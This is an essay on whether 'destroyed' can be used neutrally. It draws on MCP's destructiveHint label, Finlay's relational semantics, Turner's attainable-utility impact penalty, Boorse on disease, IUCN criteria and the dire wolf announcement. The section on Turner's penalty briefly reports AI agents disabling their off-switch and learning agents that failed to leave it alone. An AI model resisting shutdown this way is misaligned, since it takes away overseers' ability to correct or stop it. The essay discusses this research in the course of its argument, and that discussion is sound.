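These measures come from an earlier period of research on AI agents. Many agents now rely on language models that call other programs, or "tools", to edit files, change databases or send messages, and developers often use simple labels to mark the risky operations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools, includes a label called *destructiveHint*. According to MCP Blog (2026), a revision of the standard introduced it in March 2025, but developers have been slow to adopt such labels.

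According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the label applies to tools that modify something and indicates whether the change is "destructive (as opposed to additive)". An application can use it to decide whether to ask a person for confirmation before running the tool. MCP Blog gives deleting and overwriting as examples of destructive changes. The definition is worded neutrally, and it can be applied fairly neutrally because computers already divide data into files, records and fields. A programmer can tell that a tool deletes records without knowing whether anyone wants them.

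The choice of unit still matters, as it did for the vase. Suppose a tool adds a line to a diary by saving a new version of the whole file. The change is additive if the unit is the line, but if the unit is the file, the tool has overwritten the old version. A tool might "delete" a record by marking it as hidden, which leaves all the data in place. Adding a million meaningless entries to the parish register would be additive, although it could make the register useless.

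Developers don't all use the label in the same way. PraisonAI's *MCP Tool Annotations Module* describes it as covering "destructive/irreversible" effects, but an effect can be one without the other. A deleted file can be restored by anyone with a backup, and a sent email may be impossible to take back even though sending it deletes nothing. An agent that asked for permission only before deleting things might therefore send an email that ruined someone's reputation without asking.

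*Set destructiveHint in tool annotations*, by DaleSeo, describes a software change that uses a much broader category. For tools that use GraphQL, a language for requesting and changing data, it sets destructiveHint to "false" for operations that only read data and "true" for all operations that can change it. A tool that posts a new comment therefore counts as destructive, although it may leave every older comment untouched. The rule is easy to apply, but like Yudkowsky's "any impact", it doesn't separate destruction from change.

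The label also has only two values, so a tool that deletes one file can get the same label as a tool that deletes a thousand. It describes what a tool can do rather than what it did on a particular occasion, and Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* states that the label is not guaranteed to be accurate.

If a developer leaves the label out, the standard treats any tool that changes things as possibly destructive. This default makes sense if losing a file is worse than getting an unnecessary request for confirmation, and that is a judgement about what matters. The same rule would work poorly for describing the past, because a historian who wrote "destroyed" wherever the records didn't show what had happened to a building would often be wrong.

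## The view that things are destroyed or preserved only relative to someone's interests

People who measure destruction have to decide what to count, and they usually count something that somebody wants. On a relational account, this isn't a defect in their measures, because "destroyed" implicitly refers to a person or group, much as "nearby" implicitly refers to a location. Nobody can check whether a church is nearby without knowing which location the speaker means.

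### Filling the empty place

The account could take this form:

*x is destroyed for S when x has changed so much that S can no longer get from it, even with considerable effort, what S wanted from it.*

On this view, something is preserved for a person or group if they can still get what they wanted from it. Suppose a dam floods a valley where a villager wants to tend her parents' graves and an engineer wants to store clean water for the city. The flooding destroys the valley for the villager but not for the engineer. Both people can accept both claims, because approving or disapproving of the dam doesn't change whether anyone can tend a grave under thirty metres of water.

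Because the definition mentions what S wanted, a surveyor can apply it by asking people what they want. If it mentioned what was good for S, she would have to judge what was good for the villager, and she might think that tending graves did the villager no good. But wants can change. If the company had spent ten years persuading the villagers to stop caring about the graves, the flood might have destroyed nothing that they still wanted. The surveyor would then have to decide whether to use their wants from before or after the campaign.

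The definition also has trouble with tumours. A surgeon can destroy a tumour without destroying it *for* anyone, because nobody wanted anything from it.

### Good for whom, and for what?

The philosopher Stephen Finlay has developed a relational account of "good" that suggests a way round this problem. Finlay (2020), in *A “Good” Explanation of Five Puzzles about Reasons*, points out that when someone calls a thing good, a listener can ask "good for whom?" or "good for what?" "Umbrellas are good" usually means that using them is good for staying dry. If a painter has just asked how to suggest rain in a picture, the same sentence means that depicting umbrellas is good for that. Finlay's analysis is roughly:

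*"It is good for end e that p" means: p makes e more probable.*

Gregory (2015), in a review of Finlay's book *Confusion of Tongues*, explains that an end can be any outcome, whether or not anyone has it as a goal. The book analyses "good", "ought" and "reason", but one could extend the idea and say that a thing is destroyed relative to an end when a change leaves it with almost no chance of serving that end. A surgeon could then destroy a tumour relative to the end of its further growth, even though he is glad to prevent that growth.

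Like Väyrynen's account, the extended account would trace the critical tone of "destroyed" to how people use the word. Finlay thinks that when a speaker leaves the end unstated, listeners tend to assume she wants it. A villager who says "The dam destroyed the valley" therefore leads listeners to think that she wanted whatever the valley no longer provides. If she says "The dam destroyed the valley for sheep farming", they have less reason to think so.

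A villager might object that the church mattered for its own sake, not for anything it provided. Finlay takes "good for its own sake" literally, as "good for the purpose of promoting itself". This makes everything good for its own sake, which Gregory calls an unexpected conclusion. Finlay replies that people say such trivial things to press others to change their goals. Treating the church's continued existence as the relevant end doesn't help much with "destroyed". Relative to that end, the dam destroyed the church only if the church no longer exists, and the villager and the engineer may disagree about whether it does.

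It is also doubtful that filling the empty place always produces a plain fact. Laskowski's *How to Pull a Metaphysical Rabbit out of an End-Relational Semantic Hat* argues that Finlay's semantics leads to a purely naturalistic view of "good" only with extra assumptions, which opponents might reject, about how the context supplies the missing end. "The dam destroyed the valley for everyone who matters" has no empty place, but it is hardly neutral. Rowland's *Reasons as the Unity among the Varieties of Goodness* (2016) analyses "good for" in terms of certain agents' reasons to take a favourable attitude. If this analysis is right, "good for the villagers" is still a claim about reasons, even though it names the villagers. The surveyor can avoid both problems by filling the place with something she can check, such as "for visiting the graves on foot".

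### Why this isn't relativism about truth

A woman in Leeds who says "It's raining" and a man in Cairo who says "It isn't raining" can both be right, because they are talking about different cities. On the relational account, the villager and the engineer are also making claims about different things. She means that the valley is destroyed relative to an interest in tending graves, he means that it isn't destroyed relative to an interest in supplying water, and each claim is true no matter who assesses it. A relativist about truth would say instead that they are discussing a single claim, which is true relative to her and false relative to him.

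The relational account makes it hard to see what the two speakers are arguing about, because it treats them as making different claims. Finlay calls this the problem of lost disagreement in *Disagreement Lost and Found*. It affects every view on which different speakers use the same moral sentence to say different things. In Finlay's example, Immanuel and Jeremy both say that one ought to tell the truth even to axe-wielding maniacs. Immanuel means that telling the truth is necessary for acting on a principle one could will everyone to follow, and Jeremy means that it is necessary for maximising happiness. If Jeremy changed his mind and denied the sentence, he wouldn't be contradicting Immanuel.

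Finlay compares two explanations of how the speakers still disagree. They might have conflicting attitudes, as when the villager wants the company to leave the valley alone and the engineer wants it to build. Or they might disagree about how to use a word, such as whether "destroyed" on its own should depend on the graves or the water. Finlay tentatively prefers the first explanation, which seems right for an argument in a pub. But if a law promises compensation for "destroyed" communities, the villager and the engineer also have a practical reason to argue about the word.

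### Pebbles and an asteroid

In the series of posts *Reframing Impact*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), gives a relational account of why some events seem important. He proposes that an event matters to an agent to the extent that it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. He thinks researchers went wrong by starting with changes in the state of the world. If something scrambled a group of stars that nobody could ever reach, the state of the world would change enormously, but nobody would be any less able to achieve anything.

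Turner imagines robots called Pebblehoarders, who live on the planet Pebblia and care about collections of pebbles. One day all the pebbles turn into obsidian, which every Pebblehoarder considers worthless. For a Pebblehoarder this is a catastrophe, at least until it learns that it can make more pebbles. A human visitor would probably worry only about how the robots would behave. Turner calls the loss of the pebbles a value impact because it matters to agents with goals like the Pebblehoarders'.

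If an asteroid hit the Earth, everyone there would have a reason to mind, whatever their goals, since even a Pebblehoarder can't hoard pebbles once dead. Turner calls this objective impact, meaning that it matters to agents in general. But whether it matters to them also depends on where they are. A human living on Pebblia would be horrified by the news because of what she values, while the Pebblehoarders around her might hardly notice.

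In the discussion of the post *Attainable Utility Theory*, a reader worried that Turner's claim was tautological. Turner agreed that it was, but said that almost all earlier writing on impact had overlooked it. Another reader imagined an alien planet whose joy and suffering cancelled out by human standards. The reader thought that news that the planet had been vaporised would still feel like a big deal, even if no human could ever have affected the planet. Turner replied that to him it would only feel like learning a new fact.

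Whoever is right about the feeling, it would be odd to deny that the planet was destroyed. A relational account can say that it was destroyed for the aliens. It has more difficulty explaining how a lifeless planet that nobody has ever seen could be destroyed. Finlay's version could say that the planet was destroyed relative to some end, such as its continuing to orbit its star, but then the account no longer depends on anyone's interests.

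### The attainable-utility formula

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, turned the idea into a penalty for AI systems. An agent pursues its main goal but loses reward if an action changes how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

*Penalty(s, a) = the sum, over all goals i in the set, of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|*

Here s is the current state, a is the action and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the attainable utility for goal i, which is the total reward the agent could collect from then on if it pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. The vertical bars make gains count as much as losses. Turner and colleagues wanted this so that the penalty would apply to an agent that disabled its off-switch, which would make it better able to pursue most goals. Krakovna's relative reachability is a special case in which the goals are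 to reach particular states and only losses count.

In the paper, every Q describes what one agent could achieve, but the same arithmetic can describe two people. Suppose a villager scores one point for each year she visits the graves, and an angler scores one point for each good day's fishing. He has one good day a year on the river and would have four on the reservoir. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, one point every year forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

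| Person | Attainable utility without the dam | With the dam | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Angler | 10 | 40 | +30 |

The villager can no longer get anything she wanted from the valley, so it is destroyed for her, while the angler is better off. These are facts about two people, given their goals and the discount factor. The penalty for building the dam would be 40, the sum of the villager's loss of 10 and the angler's gain of 30, or 10 if only losses counted.

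However, the total also depends on how the points are scaled, which the facts in the table don't determine. If the angler scored a quarter of a point for each good day instead of one, his preferences would be the same, but his gain would fall to 7.5, the total would fall to 17.5, and the villager's share would rise from 25 to 57 per cent. Turner and colleagues divide the whole penalty by a scaling figure because the size of a reward is arbitrary, but this doesn't determine how much one goal should count against another.

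### Whether some destruction counts from nearly every perspective

If the asteroid is bad for almost any goal, someone might be able to call it destructive without taking sides. Turner and colleagues found some evidence that the ability to achieve one goal goes with the ability to achieve others. They tested agents in small simulated grid worlds. In one, an agent could push a crate into a corner and never get it out. To discourage such side effects without specifying them, the researchers gave the agents extra goals that assigned random values to states of the world. Five of these goals were enough to discourage side effects, whereas one would expect to need an enormous number if goals were unrelated.

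This is encouraging, but each goal in the experiment belonged to an agent standing next to the crate. An agent in another world would have lost nothing when the crate got stuck. The agents that learned by trial and error also failed a test of whether they would leave their off-switch alone, because the penalty covered too little of the delayed effect.

Whether flooding the valley looks destructive depends on which goals the describer counts. If she counts one goal for each of the 300 residents, the flooding looks destructive from nearly every perspective. If she adds one for each of the 200,000 people who will drink the water, it looks beneficial from nearly every perspective. She could also draw goals at random from all possible ones, but then hoarding pebbles might count as much as tending graves. Turner sets aside agents who think every outcome equally good, since he expects them to be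 rare under any reasonable distribution of goals. He is probably right that few people are like this, but someone still has to decide which distributions are reasonable.

Even the asteroid isn't bad from every perspective. A woman on Earth whose only wish is for her children on Pebblia to do well could get her wish even if the asteroid killed her. It is safer to claim that the asteroid prevents nearly everyone on Earth from achieving any goal that requires them to be alive. People with very different values could accept that, but it is a much weaker claim than that the asteroid is destructive from nearly every perspective.

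### Restored churches and the Bamiyan Buddhas

Conservators often describe damage without saying whom it affects. Lamarque's *Reflections on the Ethics and Aesthetics of Restoration and Conservation* notes that damage is prominent in *First Aid for Finds*, a field guide for archaeologists, where words such as "decay", "dilapidation" and "disintegration" recur. The guide's readers probably want much the same things from a pot or a coin, so there is no need to add "for archaeologists", but the omission matters more when people want different things from an object.

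The art critic John Ruskin attacked the restoration of old buildings in *The Seven Lamps of Architecture* (1849). He called it "a Lie from beginning to end" and compared a restored building to a model of a corpse with the real skeleton inside. Roark recounts in *The Afterlife of Dying Buildings* that Ruskin thought restoration "the most total destruction which a building can suffer" and would rather people honestly pulled down a building past saving. Until then, he wanted owners to hold it together with iron and timber, however ugly this looked. The French architect Eugène Viollet-le-Duc held nearly the opposite view. In a talk about old buildings, Scott quotes him as saying that to restore a building is to recover a perfection that may never have existed.

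Suppose masons replace half the worn stones of a medieval church with new ones cut to the original pattern. Ruskin and Viollet-le-Duc could agree on how many stones were new. They might disagree about other facts, such as whether modern masons can carve as medieval ones did, but even a perfect copy probably wouldn't have satisfied Ruskin. According to *John Ruskin’s conservation movement*, his objection rested on the moment of a building's original creation, which nobody can repeat. For him, the church was the work of particular masons, so it couldn't survive the loss of their work. Someone who thinks of the church mainly as a design could say that the restoration saved it. The disagreement is about what the church is, although what Ruskin and Viollet-le-Duc each admired in old buildings may well have influenced their views.

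A relational account would say that the masons destroyed the church for people who want to see medieval carving and preserved it for people who want to see a complete Gothic building. Ruskin would have denied that he meant this. He insisted in *The Lamp of Memory* that whether to preserve old buildings was "no question of expediency or feeling", and he thought they belonged partly to their builders and partly to later generations. A defender of the relational account could put the dead builders and future visitors in the place of S, but a surveyor couldn't ask either group what they wanted.

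In 2001 the Taliban blew up the Bamiyan Buddhas, two giant statues that Buddhists had carved into a cliff in Afghanistan some fourteen centuries earlier. The Taliban and their critics agreed that this destroyed the statues. They disagreed about whether it was a crime or the proper treatment of idols, which is a question of values. The simple relational account has trouble explaining why the Taliban agreed, because they wanted nothing from the statues and so had lost nothing. The version with ends does better, since the Taliban could say that they had destroyed the statues relative to worship, an end they opposed.

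The archaeologist Cornelius Holtorf has argued that loss can create heritage as well as reduce it. The empty niches at Bamiyan now commemorate the statues' destruction in 2001, and UNESCO added the site to its World Heritage List in 2003. Holtorf can accept that the statues are rubble. If heritage consists of old objects, Afghanistan has less of it than before, but if it consists of the ways people use and remember the past, the explosions may have added some. The villagers might likewise start a yearly boat trip to the spot above their drowned church. Someone who had never cared about the church might value the trip, but it would be little comfort to a woman who wanted to sit in her family's pew. Holtorf and his critics disagree partly about what heritage is and partly about how much the new kind makes up for the old.

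### Whose perspectives to include

The main objection to the relational account is that a report can be slanted even if each relative claim in it is neutral, because the describer chooses whose interests to include. One surveyor might report that the dam destroyed the valley for the villagers, the sheep farmers and the vicar. Another might report that it preserved or improved the valley for the engineer, the angler and a family in the city. Every claim in both reports could be true and neutral in wording and application, but readers would get opposite impressions of the dam. A report is not neutral in selection if the surveyor chose people whose losses or gains seemed important to her.

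A defender can reply that a describer should report all the perspectives. This is good advice when few people are involved. In the valley, a surveyor could interview all 300 villagers, and a reader who cared about the angler could check the list for him and object if he was missing.

But on Finlay's version, where an end need not be anyone's goal, the list would be endless. After almost any change, a thing can no longer serve some end but can still serve another. Limiting the list to the interests of actual beings makes it finite, but the surveyor then has to decide whether herons, the dead and people not yet born have interests, and anyone who compares futures that include advanced AI has to decide the same about AI systems. She also has to decide how to group these beings. The two sides look equal if "the villagers" and "the water users" get one line each, but if every person gets a line,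 the villagers fill about one page in every 670.

A surveyor could limit her influence by choosing a rule before she knew what results it would produce. She might give one line to each living person who had used the valley in the past ten years or would drink its water in the next ten. Anyone could check whether she had followed the rule and work out whom it excluded. People who think the dead have a claim on their graves would still object that the rule left out those buried in the churchyard.

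## The view that the value choices should be stated rather than removed

A surveyor who publishes her rule for choosing whose losses to report lets readers see her values and object to them, though those values still shape the report. Many philosophers of science recommend such disclosure whenever a useful description depends on a value judgement. According to Brown, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, most specialists now reject the ideal of a value-free science.

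### Mixed claims

"Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" looks like an ordinary scientific finding, but researchers can't test it until they decide what well-being is. Some psychologists measure the balance of pleasant over unpleasant emotions, some ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, and others look for strengths such as competence and a sense of meaning. Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls such a finding a mixed claim. A claim is mixed when

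1. it is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation, and
2. the definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement.

A prudential judgement is about what is good for a person. "The dam lowered the villagers' quality of life" is a mixed claim, because someone has to decide what a good life includes before anyone can check whether the claim is true.

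How researchers define well-being limits what they can find. A psychologist who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can't identify someone who is doing well but complains constantly. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that a high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being, so whether economic growth makes people better off may depend on which of the two is measured.

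A mixed claim need not praise or blame anything. *Towards a direct role for values in the heart of science* points out that Alexandrova requires only that evaluative considerations affect how researchers define their terms, and that the definitions themselves can be purely descriptive. An ecologist who counts a wetland's plant species because she cares about rare mosses uses such a definition.

Holroyd follows Nagel's distinction between characterizing and appraising, and would have her write "If 'destroyed' means..." before the figure. Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to decide which conditionals are worth investigating, and considers three ways to keep that decision out of science. First, scientists could adopt the community's own definition, but people within a community disagree, and any method of settling their disagreement is normative. Second, they could investigate every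 definition, but there are too many, including definitions of well-being as knowledge of God and as a meditative state. Third, they could leave the choice to philosophers or voters.

Her main reply to the last suggestion is that scientists learn about values by studying facts. Researchers who followed divorced people for years came to see divorce as an opportunity for personal growth as well as a loss. Someone who interviewed many relocated villagers might similarly learn that they missed their neighbours more than their houses, and would then be better able than a philosopher to decide what to measure.

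This is a good reason to involve scientists in the choice, but a weak objection to conditionals. The ecologist can use everything she knows about wetlands to choose her definition and then state it in an "if" clause.

### Three rules for handling them

Alexandrova worries about two dangers, imposition and inattention. Imposition occurs when scientists build in a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. For example, a government might measure national well-being by emotions alone when its citizens also care about justice and mutual trust. Inattention occurs when scientists don't notice that they have made a value judgement. She reports that a UK Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

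She proposes three rules:

1. Find the value judgements in the methods and measures, and state them.
2. Check whether the finding holds whichever side of the disagreement about values is right.
3. If it doesn't, consult the relevant parties.

The second rule is probably the most useful for writing neutrally. If the whole wetland lies under thirty metres of water, it is gone whether the ecologist counts hectares, marsh plants or litres filtered, so she needn't defend any of these measures. If the lake covers only part of the wetland, the measures give different results, and she has to apply the third rule.

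Alexandrova's example of consultation is an inquiry held between 2010 and 2012, in which the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. The final list included happiness, life satisfaction and a sense of meaning, along with life expectancy and educational achievement. She would like panels of scholars, the researchers who collect the data, officials who use it and a representative sample of the people it affects. A measure that survives such scrutiny has what she calls procedural objectivity, which gives the people who took part a reason to trust it. She also requires that, once the value choices are made, values play no further part in deciding whether the hypothesis is true.

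The statistics office avoided many disputes by including as many items as was practical, but this doesn't help a reader when happiness rises and life expectancy falls. The result of a consultation also depends on who attends. A panel with equal numbers of villagers and city residents might choose a different measure from a panel that reflected their shares of the population. Alexandrova recognises that deciding who should be on a panel is hard, but she doesn't think the problem is intractable.

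Dupré's *Fact and Value* gives a further reason not to replace evaluative words with technical ones. A sociologist could report a country's murders per head instead of calling it violent, but a politician wants to know whether the number is high, and whether it is bad enough to act on. Precise criteria don't remove this interest. Inspectors may have exact standards for a class 1 potato, but the standards exist because people care which potatoes they eat.

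Dupré concludes that wholly value-free statements are value-free because they concern matters of merely academic interest. This seems too strong. "The water over the churchyard is thirty metres deep" matters a great deal to a woman whose parents are buried there, and she can check it with a weighted line. Because of what she already wants to do in the churchyard, the depth gives her a reason to object without any evaluative word.

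### Boorse's value-free account of disease

Other philosophers think scientists should look harder for variables that don't depend on values. The best-developed attempt concerns disease. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, argues that diseases are not simply conditions people dislike. Cowpox could save a person's life during a smallpox epidemic, and short sight might keep a man out of the infantry, but both are still diseases. Being short may reduce someone's quality of life more than a minor allergy does, but it isn't normally a disease. Boorse also argues that diseases are not simply whatever doctors treat, since doctors perform abortions without regarding an unwanted pregnancy as a disease.

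His own definition has four parts:

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with a uniform functional design, specifically an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution, within that class, to the individual's survival and reproduction.
3. An organism is healthy if each part is ready to perform all its normal functions with at least typical efficiency.
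4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

On this account, a doctor can establish that a woman's kidney is diseased by comparing it with the kidneys of other women her age, without asking whether she minds. An ecologist could likewise call a marsh damaged if it filters less water than is typical for marshes of its kind. But if farmers have partly drained most such marshes, a heavily drained one may count as normal. The ecologist would have to decide whether to compare it only with undrained marshes.

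Kingma (2007) argues in *What is it to be healthy?* that if heavy drinkers formed their own reference class, their damaged livers would count as healthy on Boorse's account, because they would be typical of the class. Boorse can't exclude the class on the grounds that its members are diseased, because he is trying to define disease. Saying that the right classes are natural or uniform doesn't help either, since people with a particular genetic syndrome also occur in nature and can be very alike.

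Kingma then imagines a rival theory that differs from Boorse's only in adding sexual orientation to the reference classes. On Boorse's theory, homosexuality interferes with typical reproductive function and so counts as a disease, though he denies that this makes it bad or means that anyone ought to treat it. On the rival theory, homosexuality is healthy. Kingma thinks no empirical fact shows which theory has the right classes.

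Kingma expects Boorse to reply that the rival theory is about something other than health. He had written elsewhere that the choice of wood over concrete for a house is evaluative, but that it doesn't make the concepts of wood and concrete value-laden. Kingma accepts this, but concludes that his theory is value-free only once someone has fixed the reference classes. *Health and Reference Classes* (2020) defends Boorse and others who define health without values, arguing that her charge of circularity rests on excessive methodological demands. It also denies that personal or cultural values are needed to distinguish health from pathology.

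Boorse concedes that a biologist's interests partly determine which goals an organism's functions serve, and he chooses survival and reproduction because these seem to be the goals used in physiology textbooks. Somebody must also decide how far below average a kidney's function has to fall before it counts as dysfunction, and *The Quantitative Problem for Theories of Dysfunction and Disease* notes that drawing this line seems to involve value judgements.

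The remark about wood and concrete seems right about what words mean. Once Boorse has stated his classes, goals and cut-off, two doctors with opposite values can apply his definition and get the same answer. But people treat a condition differently when they hear it called a disease, so a writer who used "disease" in Boorse's sense without explaining it could easily mislead them.

### Whether a disease has to do harm

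In *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1* (2014), Jerome Wakefield agrees with Boorse that every medical disorder involves the failure of some part to perform its biological function, and that whether a part has failed is a factual matter. But he adds that the failure must also harm the person, which is a value judgement. His counterexamples to Boorse include healthy people who carry an infection, and people with *situs inversus totalis*, whose internal organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement.

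Boorse answers in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory* (2024) that each of Wakefield's cases either involves no dysfunction, as with the reversed organs, or is one that medicine does class as a disorder. He also thinks that requiring harm would exclude diseases in their early stages. Pathologists define emphysema by a kind of damage to the air spaces of the lungs, and by that definition as much as half the population may have it, mostly without symptoms. A US health survey puts the figure at 18 in every 1,000 people, because it counts only those who have been told by a health worker that they have it. A newspaper could truthfully print either figure, but a reader who saw both without their definitions would probably think one was a mistake.

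Dussault (2022), in *A clarification on the Boorse–Wakefield debate about health*, points out that Boorse's and Wakefield's theories compete only if they are about the same concept. Boorse might be analysing a theoretical concept of abnormality and Wakefield a concept that guides treatment. Wakefield resists this because he provisionally assumes that doctors, pathologists and the public share one concept of disorder. But a describer doesn't have to settle the matter. She can report the dysfunction and the harm separately, so that a reader who disagrees about the harm can still use what she says about the dysfunction.

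### Extinct species and collapsed ecosystems

Conservationists have tried to write definitions that assessors with different values can apply in the same way. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) publishes one Red List for species and another for ecosystems. The table compares their main thresholds for decline.

| Category | Species | Ecosystems |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Population down 30% in ten years or three generations, whichever is longer | Area down 30% in 50 years, or 50% since about 1750 |
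| Endangered | Down 50% over the same period | Down 50% in 50 years, or 70% since about 1750 |
| Critically Endangered | Down 80% over the same period | Down 80% in 50 years, or 90% since about 1750 |
| Final category | Extinct: "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died" | Collapsed: "defining biotic or abiotic features are lost from all occurrences" |

(For species, the percentages are higher if the causes of the decline are reversible, understood and no longer operating. An ecosystem must also have ceased to sustain its characteristic native species before it counts as collapsed.)

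The criterion for an extinct species needs almost no baseline, because a species with no living members is extinct whatever its population used to be. But it does depend on which animals belong to the species. In 2025 only two northern white rhinoceroses were known to survive, both female. Most zoologists class them as a subspecies, but some have argued that they are a separate species. When the last one dies, whether the world has lost a species or a subspecies will depend on the classification used.

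The choice to date a species' loss to the death of its last member is also open to challenge. Lonesome George, the last known Pinta Island tortoise, lived in captivity for forty years and died in 2012 without surviving offspring. Someone who thinks a species is lost once it can no longer breed would date the loss much earlier.

For the lesser categories, the result can depend on the baseline. Suppose hunters reduced a bird from a million to 20,000 a century ago and its numbers have been steady since. If a generation lasts four years, decline is assessed over twelve years, and the bird has not declined over that period. Ecosystem assessors can look much further back. If a type of marsh covered 10,000 hectares in 1750, 3,000 fifty years ago and 2,400 today, it has lost 20% in the past fifty years, which is below every threshold, but 76% since 1750, which makes it Endangered.

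Calling an ecosystem "collapsed" requires a further choice. An ecosystem has no last individual, so assessors have to say which features define it and at what point those features have gone. The scientists who developed the criteria classed the Aral Sea as collapsed after irrigation had diverted its rivers and most of its native animals had disappeared. Parts of the old basin still hold water, and fishing has recovered in the northern part since Kazakhstan completed a dam there in 2005. Someone who defined the sea by its fishery might say that some of it had survived.

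Such choices need not express moral values. An ecologist might define a marsh by its water level because the water level explains which plants grow there. In its guidelines, the IUCN asks assessors to describe what collapse would look like for each ecosystem, which is close to Alexandrova's first rule.

### The dire wolf announcement

In April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had recovered DNA from an ancient tooth and skull, made 20 edits to the genome of grey wolf cells, and used dogs as surrogate mothers. Three white pups were born. The company called the dire wolf the world's first successfully de-extinct animal.

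The argument was about what makes an animal a dire wolf; hardly anyone disputed the edits or the births. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, told *New Scientist* that the company was using the morphological species concept, under which "if they look like this animal, then they are the animal". Many biologists instead classify animals by descent. The pups descend from grey wolves, whose ancestors separated from those of dire wolves more than five million years ago, according to a 2021 genetic study.

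The IUCN's Canid Specialist Group, which advises on wolves, dogs and foxes, said that the animals were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them. The IUCN uses "proxy" to mean a substitute that represents an extinct form in some respect, such as its appearance or ecological role. The group added that making look-alikes would not change the conservation status of an extinct species. In May, Shapiro told *New Scientist* that the pups were grey wolves with 20 edits and that nobody could bring back an animal identical to an extinct one. She said the company had said this from the start.

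Alexandrova's second rule gives a fairly clear result here. By descent, the pups are not dire wolves. Genetically, they are far closer to grey wolves. Colossal put the similarity between the two species' DNA at 99.5%, which leaves roughly 12 million differences in a genome of 2.4 billion letters. Even on the morphological concept the claim is doubtful, because nobody knows from bones alone what colour a dire wolf was. Whether "Scientists have restored the dire wolf" is true therefore depends on which definition is used, while "Three grey wolves with 20 edits to their genomes have been born" is true on all of the definitions.

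Shapiro did state her definition, but far more people saw the headlines than the explanation. Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, welcomed the announcement and said he hoped the country would one day not need an endangered species list. Someone who believed a company had restored one lost species might well worry less about losing another. A definition in an interview does little to prevent that, and it would have been better to put "edited grey wolves" in the announcement.

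### Whether a long enough list would be neutral

If every definition involves a choice, a surveyor can't avoid the problem by recording everything about a valley instead, because any finite description omits something. She could select her facts by lot, however, so some philosophers are wrong to infer that every description must reflect its author's values. Most facts selected this way would concern pebbles and blades of grass, and the list might not mention that anyone had lived there, so the neutral selection would be nearly useless.

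A very long list would do better. With ten million entries, it could include the graves, the moss, the parish records and the pebbles, and few readers could complain that it left out what mattered to them. It would be useful as an archive, because a villager and an engineer could each write their own summary from it and check the other's.

A list of ten million entries would not help readers compare the valley with and without the dam. Most of the entries would differ, and readers would have to decide which differences to count. They could avoid weighing entries against each other if the dam left some people better off and nobody worse off, but the villagers lose and the city gains. Dupré shows how little the test of whether anyone is left worse off can settle. If one man owned everything in the world and enjoyed owning all of it, giving a crust of bread to a starving child would leave him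 slightly worse off, so the test would not favour the gift.

To get a single figure, someone has to choose weights. Dupré's example is inflation. Suppose food prices rise by 10%, air fares fall by 10%, and a country spends half its money on each. A statistician who weights prices by total spending will report no inflation, but a family too poor to fly will pay 10% more for what it buys. A complete list of prices wouldn't prevent this, because the statistician already has one. Dupré thinks the right weights depend on what the index is for, and that pensioners might need their own index. The surveyor could likewise publish one summary for the villagers and one for the city, with the weights beside each. A reader who wanted to know whether the dam had done more good than harm would still have to decide how much each summary should count.

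## Whether judging that something survived is already a value judgement

A surveyor who publishes one summary for the villagers and another for the city still has to decide whether to list the village as something that no longer exists. The simplest definition of "destroyed" is probably "something happened to it, and it no longer exists". It makes no reference to regret or anyone's interests, and it fits a tumour as well as an archive. But if nobody can tell whether a thing still exists without judging what was good or important about it, even this definition is value-laden.

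If survival is purely a matter of fact, the surveyor can say "it no longer exists" whenever people dispute the word "destroyed". If it depends on a value judgement, Väyrynen's view that "destroyed" expresses no criticism helps her much less.

### What a thing can survive

A thing's persistence conditions are the conditions under which it still exists after a change. They differ between kinds of thing. A snowman can't survive melting, but the water in it can, and a football club can survive the departure of every player. It is less clear whether a village can survive being moved four kilometres.

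The best-known puzzle about persistence goes back to Plutarch. The planks of the Ship of Theseus decay, and people replace them one at a time until none of the original wood is left. Thomas Hobbes added that someone might collect the old planks and put them back together in the same order. There would then be two ships, which can't both be the one Theseus sailed. A museum curator who wants wood that Theseus walked on would probably choose the old planks, while a captain who needs to carry passengers would choose the repaired ship because it floats.

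Philosophers disagree about what determines a thing's persistence conditions, meaning which changes it can survive. David Wiggins argued that they depend on what the thing is. An oak can survive losing its leaves every autumn but not burning to ash, and botanists learn this by studying oaks. People need a concept of an oak to pick one out, but the concept doesn't determine what the tree can survive. Wiggins's account works less well for ships, since no law of nature governs how a ship develops.

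In *Ordinary Objects* (2007), Amie Thomasson traces persistence conditions to the rules people follow when they use words like "ship". These rules determine when someone can correctly call today's ship the same one as yesterday's. If they don't cover Hobbes's two ships, there may be nothing more to discover about which is the original.

Neither view settles whether judging that something survived is a value judgement. Suppose people have a rule that a village moves with its residents, because they care more about neighbours than about land. Someone who cared only about land could still apply the rule, just as doctors with opposite values can apply Boorse's definition of disease. Wiggins might also be right that the nature of a thing determines what it can survive, and people might still let their values guide their guesses about its nature.

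People can also disagree about survival without disagreeing about values. In *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle*, Rose, Machery and colleagues presented the case to nearly 3,000 people in 22 countries. The results suggested that people use two criteria, continuity of form and continuity of matter, which favour different ships. *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020) argues that this doesn't show whether the case is a genuine puzzle. According to *Two Ships of Theseus*, the objection is that the study found sharp disagreement between participants but didn't show that any single participant felt torn. Either way, neither criterion requires anyone to decide which ship is better.

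### Changes for better and worse

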